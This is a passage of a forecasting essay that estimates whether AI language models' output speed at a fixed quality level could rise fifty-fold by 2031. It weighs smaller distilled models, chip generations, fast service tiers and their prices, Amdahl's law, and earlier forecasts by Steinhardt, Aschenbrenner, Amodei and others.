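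*The Price of Progress* follows the lowest price on the market to separate the cost of a model from the premium for fast service. This is sensible for a study of cost, but it means the trend comes from the suppliers with the strongest reason to use large, slow batches.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) breaks the price per token down into the cost of an operation, the operations per parameter and the number of parameters needed for a given performance. The formula has no separate term for profit or batch size, so a change in either looks like technical progress. The paper uses Epoch AI's slowest price trend, a 9-fold fall per year, partly to limit this error. By contrast, *Photons = Tokens* (2026) counts hardware, quantisation, better software and smaller models as reductions in the energy per token, and price competition as a reduction only in the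 dollar price.

The price of a given level of quality can fall much more than speed rises. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* compares GPT-4 from June 2023 with the later Llama 3.3 70B on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The two had the same score, but the cost per task fell from about $0.60 to $0.0014, or 430-fold. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3 70B, for which Erdil's simple model gives a top speed of 235 tokens per second on H100s. That is only about four times the 56 it gives for GPT-4 on the same hardware.

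Using fewer tokens can make a task cheaper and faster without lowering the price per token or raising output speed. To answer about 27% of the questions in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell about threefold. Since the number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, the price per token must have almost tripled. At equal output speed, the newer model would have finished 8.6 times sooner. This benefits users but does not count towards a fifty-fold rise in tokens per second.

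### Equal scores, unequal models

A small model may match a large one on a test but fail on harder work. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested models of several sizes that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On arithmetic and algorithmic problems, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the problems got longer, and it fell sooner for smaller models.

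A hypothetical example shows why a short test can miss this. Suppose the chance of solving a problem with *n* steps is *e* to the power of −*n*/20 for a large model and −*n*/10 for a small one. They would succeed 90% and 82% of the time on problems with 2 steps, but 37% and 14% of the time on problems with 20 steps. The two models would look similar on a benchmark of short problems, even though an agent with a long job would do much better with the large one.

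Laber and colleagues also found that the length a model can handle grows more slowly than its size, so a model ten times smaller can handle more than a tenth of the length. Their results cover one family of models and four kinds of problem.

Epoch AI describes heavily distilled models as more brittle in general and suspects that benchmarks overstate their abilities. It also expects that below some unknown number of parameters, no amount of distillation will produce a capable general agent. So far this limit has not prevented small models from following closely behind large ones. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

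Studies of falling cost also leave out small models that miss the target score, however cheap they are. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the cost of reaching a fixed score exists only for models that can reach it. The choice of models also affects the results in *The Price of Progress*. When the paper included every open-weight model instead of only those with the best combinations of score and price, the yearly fall in price on the science test shrank from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold, and the confidence interval included no progress. The forecast question needs only one successful service, so the best models are the right ones to follow, though most small models will do worse.

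Long answers can cancel the gain in speed. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with a tenth of the training compute. It uses about 3 billion active parameters instead of 72 billion, so the square-root rule allows a speed gain of up to 4.9 times. But *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* notes that the newer model cost about the same per token and used so many more tokens that its answers were more expensive. If a model generates tokens 4.9 times as fast but needs ten times as many, the user waits about twice as long. The forecast question's limit of 27,000 output tokens per task guards against this.

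### From compute savings to output speed

If compute per token falls threefold a year for five years, it falls 243-fold (3⁵) in total. Under the square-root rule, speed rises by the square root of 243, or about 16 times. The next table converts other rates the same way. For the rate from Ho and colleagues, it first converts training compute into model size.

| Basis | Saving per year | Saving in five years | Rise in output speed |
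|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, training compute | 2.7 times | 141 times, for a model 12 times smaller | 3.4 times |
| Tadepalli, combined estimate | 2.5 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| Low end of Tadepalli's range | 1.5 times | 8 times | 2.9 times |
| High end of Tadepalli's range | 7.5 times | 24,000 times | 156 times |
| *The Price of Progress*, rounded | 3 times | 243 times | 16 times |
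| Densing law, doubling every 3.5 months | 10.8 times | 145,000 times | 380 times |
| Needed for a fifty-fold rise | 4.8 times | 2,500 times | 50 times |

A fifty-fold rise from smaller models alone would thus need a 4.8-fold saving every year, which is within Tadepalli's range but well above his central estimate. Raw price trends of 5-fold to 10-fold a year would appear to be enough, but they also reflect hardware, profit margins and batch size, so it is important to remove those effects before converting price trends into speed.

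The 16-fold figure assumes that the whole threefold saving comes from smaller models. *The Price of Progress* uses "algorithms" to mean everything except hardware and competition, which includes speculative decoding, quantisation, better kernels and shorter answers. Multiplying 16 by the gains from serving software would therefore count many improvements twice. If smaller models account for half of the progress, measured in doublings, the saving from them is 1.7-fold a year. Over five years, models would become about 16 times smaller and about 4 times as fast.

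The past test at GPT-4's quality gives a rough check on the conversion from compute to speed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b 21 months after GPT-4-1106-preview. If compute per token fell threefold a year, it would have fallen 6.8-fold in that time, and speed would have risen 2.6-fold. At launch, the ordinary service of gpt-oss-120b was 4.1 times as fast as the older model. Newer chips and better software also contributed to that increase, so 2.6 is about the right size.

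The square-root rule is less reliable for very large reductions in model size. A model 243 times smaller than Llama 3 70B would have 288 million parameters. The exact formula from Erdil's simple model puts its top speed on H100s at about 27 times that of Llama 3 70B, but the formula leaves out the fixed delays of starting each operation. The gain also depends on the smaller model being able to do the work of the larger one, and brittleness and missing knowledge are likely to be worst at that size.

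For a service that already runs near its top speed, a reasonable range for the speed gain from smaller models is therefore 4 to 16 times by December 2031. A standard tier runs further below its machine's limit, so it could gain more from the same reduction in size.

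## Whether suppliers will turn efficiency into speed

A supplier whose costs fall can give each user more tokens per second, but it can also cut the price, run a larger model for the old price or let the model reason for longer. OpenAI has put much of its recent progress into the last three. In July 2026 it said its strategy was to advance capability and efficiency together, so that each generation of models does more work at a lower cost. Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results with fewer output tokens. The standard price per million output tokens also fell, from $50 for GPT-6 Astra to $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

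Smaller models and better chips will therefore raise output speed only as far as buyers will pay for it and suppliers have the machines to provide it.

### Better answers or faster ones

In an online discussion, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that buyers will keep accepting long waits for better answers as models take on larger and more complex problems. He observed that GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5 and that people often preferred it anyway. He allowed for exceptions such as integer arithmetic, where computers already work far faster than people. For some very important decisions, he thought an AI system might even take longer than a human. He guessed that speed on the most complex work would settle within one or two orders of magnitude of human pace, but called this intuitive and speculative.

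Nobody knows how many tokens per second human thought corresponds to, but average reading speed, 5 to 6 tokens per second, is a rough guide. A hundred times that is 500 to 600 tokens per second. The forecast question's target of 2,700 is about 500 times reading speed, well above Barnett's range.

Another participant replied that an economy doubling every few weeks would have to design and build things extremely quickly, which would require much faster AI. In the nearer term, the same person expected buyers in various applications to considerably prefer models much faster than humans, sometimes at the expense of quality. OpenAI has since added an argument based on competition. It markets its Ultrafast mode for work in which delay costs money, such as diagnosing a system failure, checking suspicious transactions or answering a shopper who is about to leave. It also uses the mode to shorten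 experiment cycles in its own research.

Products on sale so far support parts of both views. Leading models have stayed at roughly the same standard speed since late 2023 while becoming far more capable, as Barnett expected. In February 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which sacrifices quality for speed. It writes more than 1,000 tokens per second, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*. Goedecke's *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* put that at about 15 times the full model's speed but found that Spark got confused and misused tools. He argued that agents are useful mainly because they make few mistakes, since users spend more time dealing with mistakes than waiting for output.

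Once several models are good enough, however, users may choose between them by speed. The software developer Alderson tried Anthropic's more capable Fable, found it slow and went back to Opus. This is one person's experience, but it shows how users can come to care less about extra quality as models improve.

*The Sol Also Rises* argues that OpenAI gave up some capability for speed. OpenAI signed a deal with Cerebras in January 2026 and reportedly finished the underlying model of GPT-5.6 Sol in March. From this, the article infers that OpenAI designed the model to fit Cerebras chips, which it calls "an enormous bet on the value of speed". The evidence is circumstantial, because the timing alone doesn't establish what limited the model's size.

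Reasoning models also reduce the conflict Barnett sees between speed and quality. A model that generates tokens fifty times as fast can write fifty times as much reasoning in the same time, so even a buyer who cares only about quality could want more tokens per second. Barnett was also describing the best models of the day, while the forecast concerns a level of quality that will be five years old in 2031. By then, buyers who want the best answers will have moved on to larger models, and those who remain are more likely to care about speed.

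### What speed sells for

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast as the standard service and cost six times as much, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the fast price by two thirds and left the standard price unchanged, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. In July, OpenAI renamed its Priority tier "Fast mode" and made it faster for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, the tier runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price.

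| Service | Speed compared with standard | Standard price | Fast price | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 times | $25 | $150 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 2.5 times | $25 | $50 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 2.5 times | $40 | $80 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | up to 2.5 times | $20 | $40 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | not given | $50 | $300 | 6 |
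| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast until February 2027 | not given | $40 | $120 | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast from March 2027 | not given | $40 | $240 | 6 |

The prices are per million output tokens. OpenAI also offers discounts to customers who are willing to wait, taking 30% off eligible background requests if they allow it up to two hours and 40% off if they allow up to eight.

The price of Anthropic's fast mode has fallen more quickly than its speed has risen. According to Anthropic, the price fell from $150 for Opus 4.6 to $40 for Opus 5.5, while the advertised speedup stayed at 2.5 times the standard speed. Goedecke put the standard speed of Opus 4.6 at 65 tokens per second, and Opus 5.5 runs at about 94. If both fast modes deliver the full speedup, the newer one is 1.4 times as fast at little more than a quarter of the price.

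It is unclear how closely these prices follow costs. Goedecke thinks Anthropic runs fast mode in smaller batches, so fewer customers share each machine. One of his readers suggested that Anthropic instead uses more aggressive speculative decoding, which would discard more drafted tokens. Either method could raise costs, and Anthropic has not said which it uses. The later drop in the price multiple may reflect better technology, a lower profit margin or both.

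The forecast question allows at most $50 per million output tokens, so even the ordinary Fast mode of GPT-6.2 Astra, at $80, would be too expensive. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, costs $10 at standard speed and $30 on Ultrafast, but the Ultrafast price will rise to $60 in March 2027, six times the standard price. A 17% cut would bring that price under the limit. If the standard price of a service as good as Astra falls to about $8 by 2031, the premium for speed is therefore unlikely to rule it out.

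### How steeply buyers value speed

Erdil's paper for Epoch AI includes a simple model of this choice. It assumes that a token becomes more valuable in proportion to the output speed raised to a power, α. A customer then picks the service with the highest value of:

> (tokens per second)^α / price per million tokens

Suppose one service runs at 50 tokens per second and costs $1, and another runs at 100 and costs $6 for the same number of tokens. If α is 2, doubling the speed makes each token worth four times as much, so a customer buys the slow service. If α is 3, it makes each token worth eight times as much, so the customer buys the fast one.

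Erdil found that α had to be about 3 to match the speeds and prices of commercial services in 2024. According to the text, the table of resulting arrangements uses this value, but the table's caption gives α as 4. If the table does use 4, its speeds are too high for customers with an α of 3.

Even customers who value speed this highly choose less than the maximum. In the table, the five models run at 50% to 64% of their top speeds. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, runs at 61 tokens per second rather than its maximum of 122, because the last gains in speed require very small batches.

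If new chips halve the cost of every speed, the formula's value doubles at every speed, so the customer's best choice stays the same. In this model, cheaper computing lowers the price without raising output speed. Technology that delivers twice the speed at the same cost doubles the speed the customer chooses.

Judging by the fast tiers of 2026, many buyers seem to value speed less than the paper estimates. If α were 3, text that arrives 2.5 times as fast would be worth 15.6 times as much per token, so every customer should have bought Anthropic's fast mode even at six times the standard price. At twice the price, anyone with an α above 0.76 should buy it. Yet the standard tiers remain in use, and Alderson wrote that he had not met anyone who used the fast variants for everyday work.

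This comparison has weaknesses because suppliers limit access to fast tiers and do not always deliver the full speed. A constant exponent also cannot hold over a wide range. With an α of 3, a fifty-fold rise in speed would make each token worth 125,000 times as much. Buyers probably value the step from 20 to 40 tokens per second far more than the step from 2,000 to 4,000.

### How much of the gain reaches the user

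One reason for diminishing value is that generating text is only part of most tasks. Suppose a task takes time *T*, and generation takes up a share *f* of it. If output becomes *s* times as fast, generation takes *fT*/*s* and everything else still takes (1 − *f*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing:

> speedup of the task = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

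However large *s* becomes, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

Alderson applied the law, using numbers he calls rough, to one turn of a coding agent that writes 50 tokens per second. Generation takes 40 seconds, tool calls take 15 and the user's review takes 10, for a total of 65 seconds. Raising output speed fivefold, to 250 tokens per second, cuts generation to 8 seconds but only about halves the total, to 33. A fifty-fold rise would cut the total to 25.8 seconds, and even instant generation would leave 25.

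Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on complete tasks. On a sample from GDPval, a test of professional work such as legal and financial documents, Ultrafast finished the same tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. On matched questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, it completed successful work 6.9 times as fast. Both gains are well below the 14-fold maximum increase in output speed.

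From the overall speedup, Amdahl's law gives the share of time that generation took. If output really was 14 times as fast during the tests, that share was 88% for GDPval and 92% for Humanity's Last Exam. The table extends these results to output fifty times as fast as the standard service.

| Work | Share spent generating | Speedup with fifty times the output speed | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
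| Alderson's agent turn | 62% | 2.5 times | 2.6 times |
| The same turn without human review | 73% | 3.5 times | 3.7 times |
| GDPval sample | 88% | 7.5 times | 8.7 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 92% | 10.2 times | 12.6 times |

The estimates from the Cerebras tests depend on the 14-fold figure, which is a maximum. If output was only ten times as fast, generation took 91% of the time on GDPval, and the upper limit on the overall speedup rises to 11.5 times. Either way, someone who already uses Ultrafast has less to gain from faster output. With the 14-fold figure, making Ultrafast fifty times as fast would speed up the GDPval tasks by a further factor of only 1.5.

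Each task also includes a wait before the first token, which fast tiers may not shorten. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says the benefit is mainly in output tokens per second.

The agent turn also shows what a buyer pays for each hour saved. At 50 tokens per second, its 40 seconds of generation produce 2,000 tokens. The next table uses GPT-6.2 Astra's prices and assumes that its Fast mode is 2.5 times as fast as standard and its Ultrafast mode 14 times as fast, the speedups OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol. It leaves out input tokens, which also cost more in the faster tiers.

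| Tier | Generation time | Cost of output | Extra cost per hour saved, compared with the next slower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 seconds | 8 cents | – |
| Fast | 16 seconds | 16 cents | $12 |
| Ultrafast until February 2027 | 2.9 seconds | 24 cents | $22 |
| Ultrafast from March 2027 | 2.9 seconds | 48 cents | $88 |

Twelve dollars an hour is well below what most programmers earn, so the ordinary fast tier looks like good value for someone waiting at the screen. A service faster than Ultrafast could save at most another 2.9 seconds per turn, which is worth 7 cents at $88 an hour. Suppliers therefore have little reason to go much faster than Ultrafast for work that a person supervises step by step.

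Long reasoning makes the case for speed much stronger. If the model in Alderson's example reasoned ten times as long, generation would take 400 seconds and the whole turn 425. Raising output speed fifty-fold would cut the turn to 33 seconds, making it almost 13 times faster. Alderson expects demand for speed to level off in general, except for work that needs huge amounts of reasoning, such as research in mathematics. Agents that work without human review also gain more, and faster tools would increase the possible speedup for everyone.

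### Why scarce capacity slows each stream

When all of a supplier's machines are busy, every fast stream leaves fewer tokens for other customers. In SemiAnalysis's test of Nvidia hardware, a tenfold rise in each user's speed multiplied the cost per token by roughly 30, so a supplier would have to raise its price by the same factor to earn as much from each chip. If it charged only twice the standard price, it would earn at least as much per chip only if total throughput fell by no more than half. A supplier with idle machines could profit from fast streams at a much lower price.

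Suppliers currently ration speed. OpenAI will choose customers for Ultrafast mode partly by how well their work suits the service, according to *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*. Anthropic sets separate usage limits for fast mode, and its coding tool drops to standard speed when a user reaches them. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says the company may also move some Fast requests to standard processing if the service is slowing down and a customer's traffic is growing too quickly.

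The shortage may last for years. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, cites Goldman Sachs figures in which demand for running AI models grows 24-fold between 2026 and 2030 while data centre capacity grows 2.2-fold. Each unit of capacity would have to produce about 11 times as much, an improvement of 82% a year, to meet demand at unchanged speeds. The figures come from a company that sells fast inference, and high prices would probably hold back some of the demand. Even so, growth in the number of users could absorb a large gain in efficiency.

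Cerebras's latest improvement increased the volume of output rather than its speed. The company's new arrangement uses graphics chips to read prompts and wafers only to write the output. Talpade reports that this produces five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same output speed. The extra capacity could let more customers use fast services.

Competition can instead push suppliers toward higher speed when many companies serve the same open model. Alderson found that hosts of GLM-5.2 offered speeds from under 30 to 129 tokens per second. The cheapest were slow, but a host that delivered 109 tokens per second charged only a little more. He expects the memory in the next generation of graphics chips to at least double output speed and thinks that good models could run at more than 500 tokens per second at reasonable prices in 2027.

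Too few customers can slow a service as well. In Erdil's model, total demand can limit how many tokens a machine sells. The cost per token is then the cost of the chips divided by that fixed output, so the supplier can cut costs by using fewer chips, which slows each stream. A supplier that kept GPT-6 Astra running in 2031 for a few remaining users would face this problem. A small new model with many users is therefore more likely to reach 2,700 tokens per second at Astra's level of quality.

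## Combining the rates into a forecast

If recent trends continue, a service on ordinary graphics chips in December 2031 will write about 27 times as fast as a service of equal quality does now. Moving to hardware built for speed could multiply that by up to 14, but only if the comparison starts from a standard tier. Suppliers have not been shrinking their best models, and without such a move the best model in December 2031 would write only about 3.5 times as fast as today's best. These calculations start from GPT-6 Astra's 54 tokens per second, so a fifty-fold rise means 2,700 tokens per second.

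### Equal quality on graphics chips

The hardware part comes from Erdil's model of inference, in which each generation of Nvidia chips raised output speed by about 25% at a fixed cost per token. With a new generation every two years, five years contain two and a half generations:

> 1.25^2.5 = 1.75

Better algorithms, including smaller models, add a gain of 15.6 times, from a threefold saving each year and the square-root rule. The two parts multiply:

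> 1.75 × 15.6 = 27

Output speed would reach about 1,470 tokens per second, and a fifty-fold rise would need a further factor of 1.8.

That factor should not be taken from serving software, because the threefold rate comes from market prices, which already include savings from serving software. Better drafting could still add a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, and 2-bit weights a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. Multiplying 27 by both gives 42 to 108, which would make a fifty-fold rise look likely, but it counts those savings twice.

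A forecaster who counts software separately must first take it out of the threefold rate. If smaller models account for half of the progress, they make output about 4 times as fast. Multiplying by 1.3 to 2.2 for better drafting and by 1.75 for hardware gives a total speedup of 9 to 15 times. This is lower than 27 because some of the other progress, such as shorter answers, reduces the cost of a task without making tokens arrive faster, so the 27-fold figure is optimistic.

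The past test at GPT-4's quality is also a reason for some caution. Ordinary services became 3.4 to 8.6 times as fast in three years, measured from the older model's launch speed. The same yearly rates would give 8 to 36 times in five years, so a 27-fold rise is in the upper part of that range.

One check on the hardware factor is a measure Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2023, which estimates how fast a forward pass can run while the chips stay fully busy. Suppose a chip processes a block of work that measures *d* in each of three dimensions. The arithmetic takes time proportional to *d*³/*C*, where *C* is the chip's arithmetic speed, and moving the data takes time proportional to *d*²/*B*, where *B* is its memory bandwidth. The smallest block that keeps the arithmetic units busy has a side proportional to *C*/*B*. Substituting this side length into *d*³/*C* gives a time proportional to *C*²/*B*³,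 so the maximum speed is proportional to *B*³/*C*².

From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose 6.7-fold and arithmetic speed 12.5-fold. The maximum speed therefore rose about 1.9-fold in four years, or 2.2-fold in five. This estimate excludes communication delays, but the result is close to 1.75.

Those delays remain an obstacle. At 2,700 tokens per second, each token takes 0.37 milliseconds, so a forward pass that yields three tokens has to finish in 1.1 milliseconds. Epoch AI's model of inference, fitted to real test runs, includes a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step, on top of the time for arithmetic and moving data. Suppliers would have to cut that delay at least 4.5-fold, through better software, faster connections or models with fewer layers.

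### The best model of each date

Someone who always uses the best available model doesn't benefit from smaller models of equal quality, because suppliers use the savings to make their leading models more capable. The 16-fold gain then drops out of the calculation. Software can now be counted separately, because the threefold trend that contained it is gone. Better drafting and 2-bit weights could together make output about 1.6 to 4 times as fast. If software doubles output speed, which is in the lower half of that range, the result is:

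> 1.75 × 2 = 3.5

A 3.5-fold gain would bring a standard tier to about 190 tokens per second. If leading models also grew to four times their present size, the square-root rule would halve the gain to 1.75 times. The leading model's rate of growth in speed since late 2023 would give a similar gain of 2.6 times in five years.

### Moving to a fast tier

The table multiplies both results by 14, the maximum speedup that OpenAI gives for Ultrafast over its standard tier.

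| Comparison | Same kind of service | Standard tier in 2026, fast tier in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | 27 times | up to 380 times |
| Best model of each date | 3.5 times | up to 49 times |

The figure of 380 is probably too high, because smaller models and faster chips both reduce the time spent reading weights, so a small model leaves the faster chip less time to save. But reaching the fifty-fold target at equal quality requires much less than a 14-fold speedup from switching. Even an ordinary fast mode, at 2.5 times the standard speed, would raise the total from 27 to 68.

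For the best model of each date, the result is just under fifty-fold. This may be too low, because it applies the slow progress of graphics chips to a service that no longer uses them. Cerebras's past pace and near-term plans suggest that a model as large as Sol could run 4 to 13 times as fast as on today's fast tier. That tier is 14 times as fast as the standard one, so the model would run at 56 to 182 times the standard speed. But leading models may be much larger than Sol by 2031, which would offset part of the gain.

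The speedup from switching to Ultrafast depends on the starting tier. *The Sol Also Rises* put OpenAI's fast coding service at about 100 tokens per second and Claude Opus 4.8's fast mode at about 150. Ultrafast, at 750 tokens per second, is 7.5 times as fast as the first and 5 times as fast as the second. If the starting tier is Ultrafast, there is no speedup to count.

Graphics chips can also provide a large one-time gain. Xiaomi MiMo's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second from a trillion-parameter model on a single server with eight graphics chips. That was about ten times the speed of Xiaomi's ordinary service, at three times the price. The engineers reduced only the model's experts to 4 bits, used DFlash to draft whole blocks of tokens, and wrote kernels to suit both changes. The service was open for two weeks in June 2026 to customers whose applications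 Xiaomi approved, so it would not have counted as being on general sale.

Steinhardt's rule is that a stream can run *k*² times as fast at *k* times the cost, so ten times the speed would cost 3.2 times as much. Xiaomi's threefold price happens to fit the rule, but it was a promotional price, and much of the speed came from quantisation and drafting, which the rule does not cover. In SemiAnalysis's test on Nvidia hardware, a similar increase in speed multiplied the cost per token by about 30.

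### Which input matters most

The calculation for equal quality on graphics chips has a central result of 27. The next table shows how that result changes when one input is changed at a time.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Rise in speed at the low value | Rise in speed at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving from algorithms | 1.8 times | 3 times | 5 times | 7.6 times | 98 times |
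| Power that converts savings into speed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 16 times | 47 times |
| Hardware gain over five years | none | 1.75 times | 3 times | 16 times | 47 times |

The low value for the yearly saving is close to the estimate that counts only smaller models, and the high value is within the confidence interval of *The Price of Progress*. The square-root rule corresponds to a power of 0.5, and Steinhardt's tests of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, suggested about 0.6. The hardware gain would be zero if suppliers used every improvement to serve more people. A gain of 3 is the low end of the speedup Nvidia reports for Rubin alone.

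All three inputs are uncertain at once, so the low and high results in the table understate the full range. Suppose each input has an 80% chance of falling within its range, that errors in one are independent of errors in the others, and that the resulting gains follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of the result then varies by about 1.28 in either direction because of the yearly saving, and by 0.55 because of each of the other inputs. Independent errors combine like the sides of a right triangle:

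> √(1.28² + 0.55² + 0.55²) = 1.5

A natural logarithm of 1.5 corresponds to a factor of about 4.5, so the 80% range runs from a 6-fold to a 121-fold rise. The chance of a rise of more than fifty-fold is about 30%.

The yearly saving accounts for roughly 73% of the variance because it compounds for five years. A central saving of 2.5-fold a year, the combined estimate from Tadepalli, lowers the result to 17-fold and the chance of a fifty-fold rise to 18%. A central hardware gain of 3-fold instead of 1.75-fold raises the chance to 48%.

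Tadepalli found a similar pattern when he studied whether AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress. He ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and all the other inputs together for 24%. A better estimate of that rate would improve both forecasts more than any other measurement would.

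### Faster research and scarce chips

The calculation assumes that the yearly saving stays constant, but AI systems already do some of the engineering that makes output faster. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, improved its own draft model and rewrote OpenAI's production kernels. If such work speeds up research, a forecast based on past rates will be too low.

In Tadepalli's model, progress in efficiency keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of efficiency. His central estimate is 1.07 doublings, but the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. AI systems must also take over research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulated cases, but he warns that the data are too weak to treat that share as the probability of an acceleration.

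Even a moderate change in the pace of efficiency gains has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose efficiency improves threefold in the first year. If the number of efficiency doublings per year then grows by 20% annually, speed would rise about 104-fold by the end of the fifth year, including the hardware gain. If that number shrinks by 20% annually instead, speed would rise only 11-fold.

A shortage of chips could slow individual streams. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Its demand figures are rough, partly because the size of the models behind them is unknown. Epoch AI expects that if these trends continue, the price of leading models will rise and everyday users will move to smaller, cheaper ones.

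A chip shortage would have mixed effects on output speed. Suppliers would have reason to run larger batches, which slow each stream, but also more reason to develop smaller models and better software. If an interruption in chip production eliminated an entire hardware generation, the hardware factor would fall from 1.75 to 1.4, and the equal-quality forecast would fall only from 27 to 22. Fast tiers are more exposed because their speed depends on special machines from a few companies.

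### What earlier forecasters expected

In 2023 Steinhardt forecast the speed of a hypothetical leading model in 2030. He put human thinking at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, per minute, and expected the model to be five times as fast. He gave a 50% chance that it would be between 0.5 and 20 times as fast. A user could raise the speed to 125 times the human pace by paying five times as much per operation.

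Steinhardt weighed the same opposing forces as in the calculation for the best model of each date. Larger models would slow output, while better hardware and software would speed it up. He also thought the practical benefits of more speed would start to diminish at around five times human pace.

The next table converts his forecast and three later ones to tokens per second. Where a forecast gives only a multiple of human speed, the table uses his figure for human thinking, though the other forecasters may have had a different pace in mind. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner considered automated researchers working at about five times human speed, or about a hundred times if a company ran only a million copies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, Amodei imagined powerful AI, possibly arriving as early as 2026, that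 would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

| Forecast | Target date | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, ordinary service | 2030 | 42 (range 4 to 170) |
| Steinhardt, at five times the cost per operation | 2030 | about 1,040 |
| Situational Awareness, with a million copies | around 2027 | about 830 |
| Amodei | 2026 or later | 83 to 830 |
| Dean | early to late 2027 | 230 to 430 |

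In November 2026, leading models' standard services produced about 50 to 99 tokens per second, and Ultrafast produced up to 750. Steinhardt's central forecast for ordinary service came true almost seven years early, when GPT-4-1106-preview launched at 50 tokens per second, and standard speeds have risen little since. Ultrafast runs at about 90 times the human pace he assumed, which is most of the way to his forecast for faster service. But he expected the extra speed to come from splitting the work among more graphics chips, and OpenAI got it by moving to a different kind of chip.

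Dean's figures come from the AI 2027 scenario and describe models that a leading company uses for its own research. He expected average speed to rise 1.9-fold during 2027 while the models shrank from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters. Under the square-root rule, that reduction alone would raise speed 2.2-fold. His headline figure is fifty times human speed, but his detailed forecast averages about twenty times.

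Memory bandwidth has improved faster than Dean assumed. He expected an Nvidia chip to have 19.2 terabytes per second in 2027, but Rubin offers 22 in 2026. He expected a Cerebras wafer to have 34,000 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 72 gigabytes of memory in 2027. The wafer in the CS-4 had 43,200 terabytes per second by August 2026, but still only 44 gigabytes of memory.

Some of the scenario's capability forecasts, by contrast, were too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario's forecast for the software test SWE-bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

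Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, took a different approach in 2025. He started from a programming task that a Cerebras machine completed in 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens per second, and listed ten ways to make it faster:

1. design programming languages that need fewer tokens
2. stop a calculation early when the answer is clear, or run several short lines of reasoning at once and keep the best
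3. shorten the reasoning
4. train the model to do its reasoning in a few forward passes
5. quantise, prune or distil the model, or merge its layers
6. run chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling
7. build more specialised chips
8. build the weights into the chip's circuits
9. retrain the model as one dense network of logic gates
10. use different hardware, such as chips that compute with light

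Gwern guessed that all of these together could cut the task to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speedup. He assumed plenty of money and engineering effort, and gave no date. The speedup is in the time to finish a task, so part of it would come from writing fewer tokens rather than from higher output speed.

Suppliers have since begun to use several of the hardware ideas. Taalas builds weights into circuits, and Cerebras has raised the clock frequency of its wafers. These products support Gwern's view that 2025 systems were far from the physical limits. They are weaker evidence of how much of the remaining gain companies will find worth paying for by 2031, and Gwern doubted that anyone would need complicated programs written in milliseconds.

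### Mistakes that change the forecast

Some mistakes can turn a forecast of less than fifty-fold into one of several hundred-fold. Total output is especially easy to misuse. *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (Amir, 2026) reported a forecast that the total output of the world's AI systems would rise from 5 billion tokens per second to 317 billion by 2030. This 63-fold rise could come entirely from more chips serving more people, with no increase in the speed of individual systems.

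| Mistake | Example | Mistaken result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a one-time gain as a trend | extending the 40-fold rise at GPT-4's quality, which includes a switch to a fast tier | 470 times in five years | about 10 times, from the ordinary service of the same model |
| Using a fall in cost as a rise in speed | a threefold saving each year | 243 times | 16 times |
| Using total output as output speed | Amir's figures | 63 times | unknown |
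| Changing the baseline | comparing standard GPT-5.6 Sol with Ultrafast | 14 times | no change within either tier |

### Probabilities

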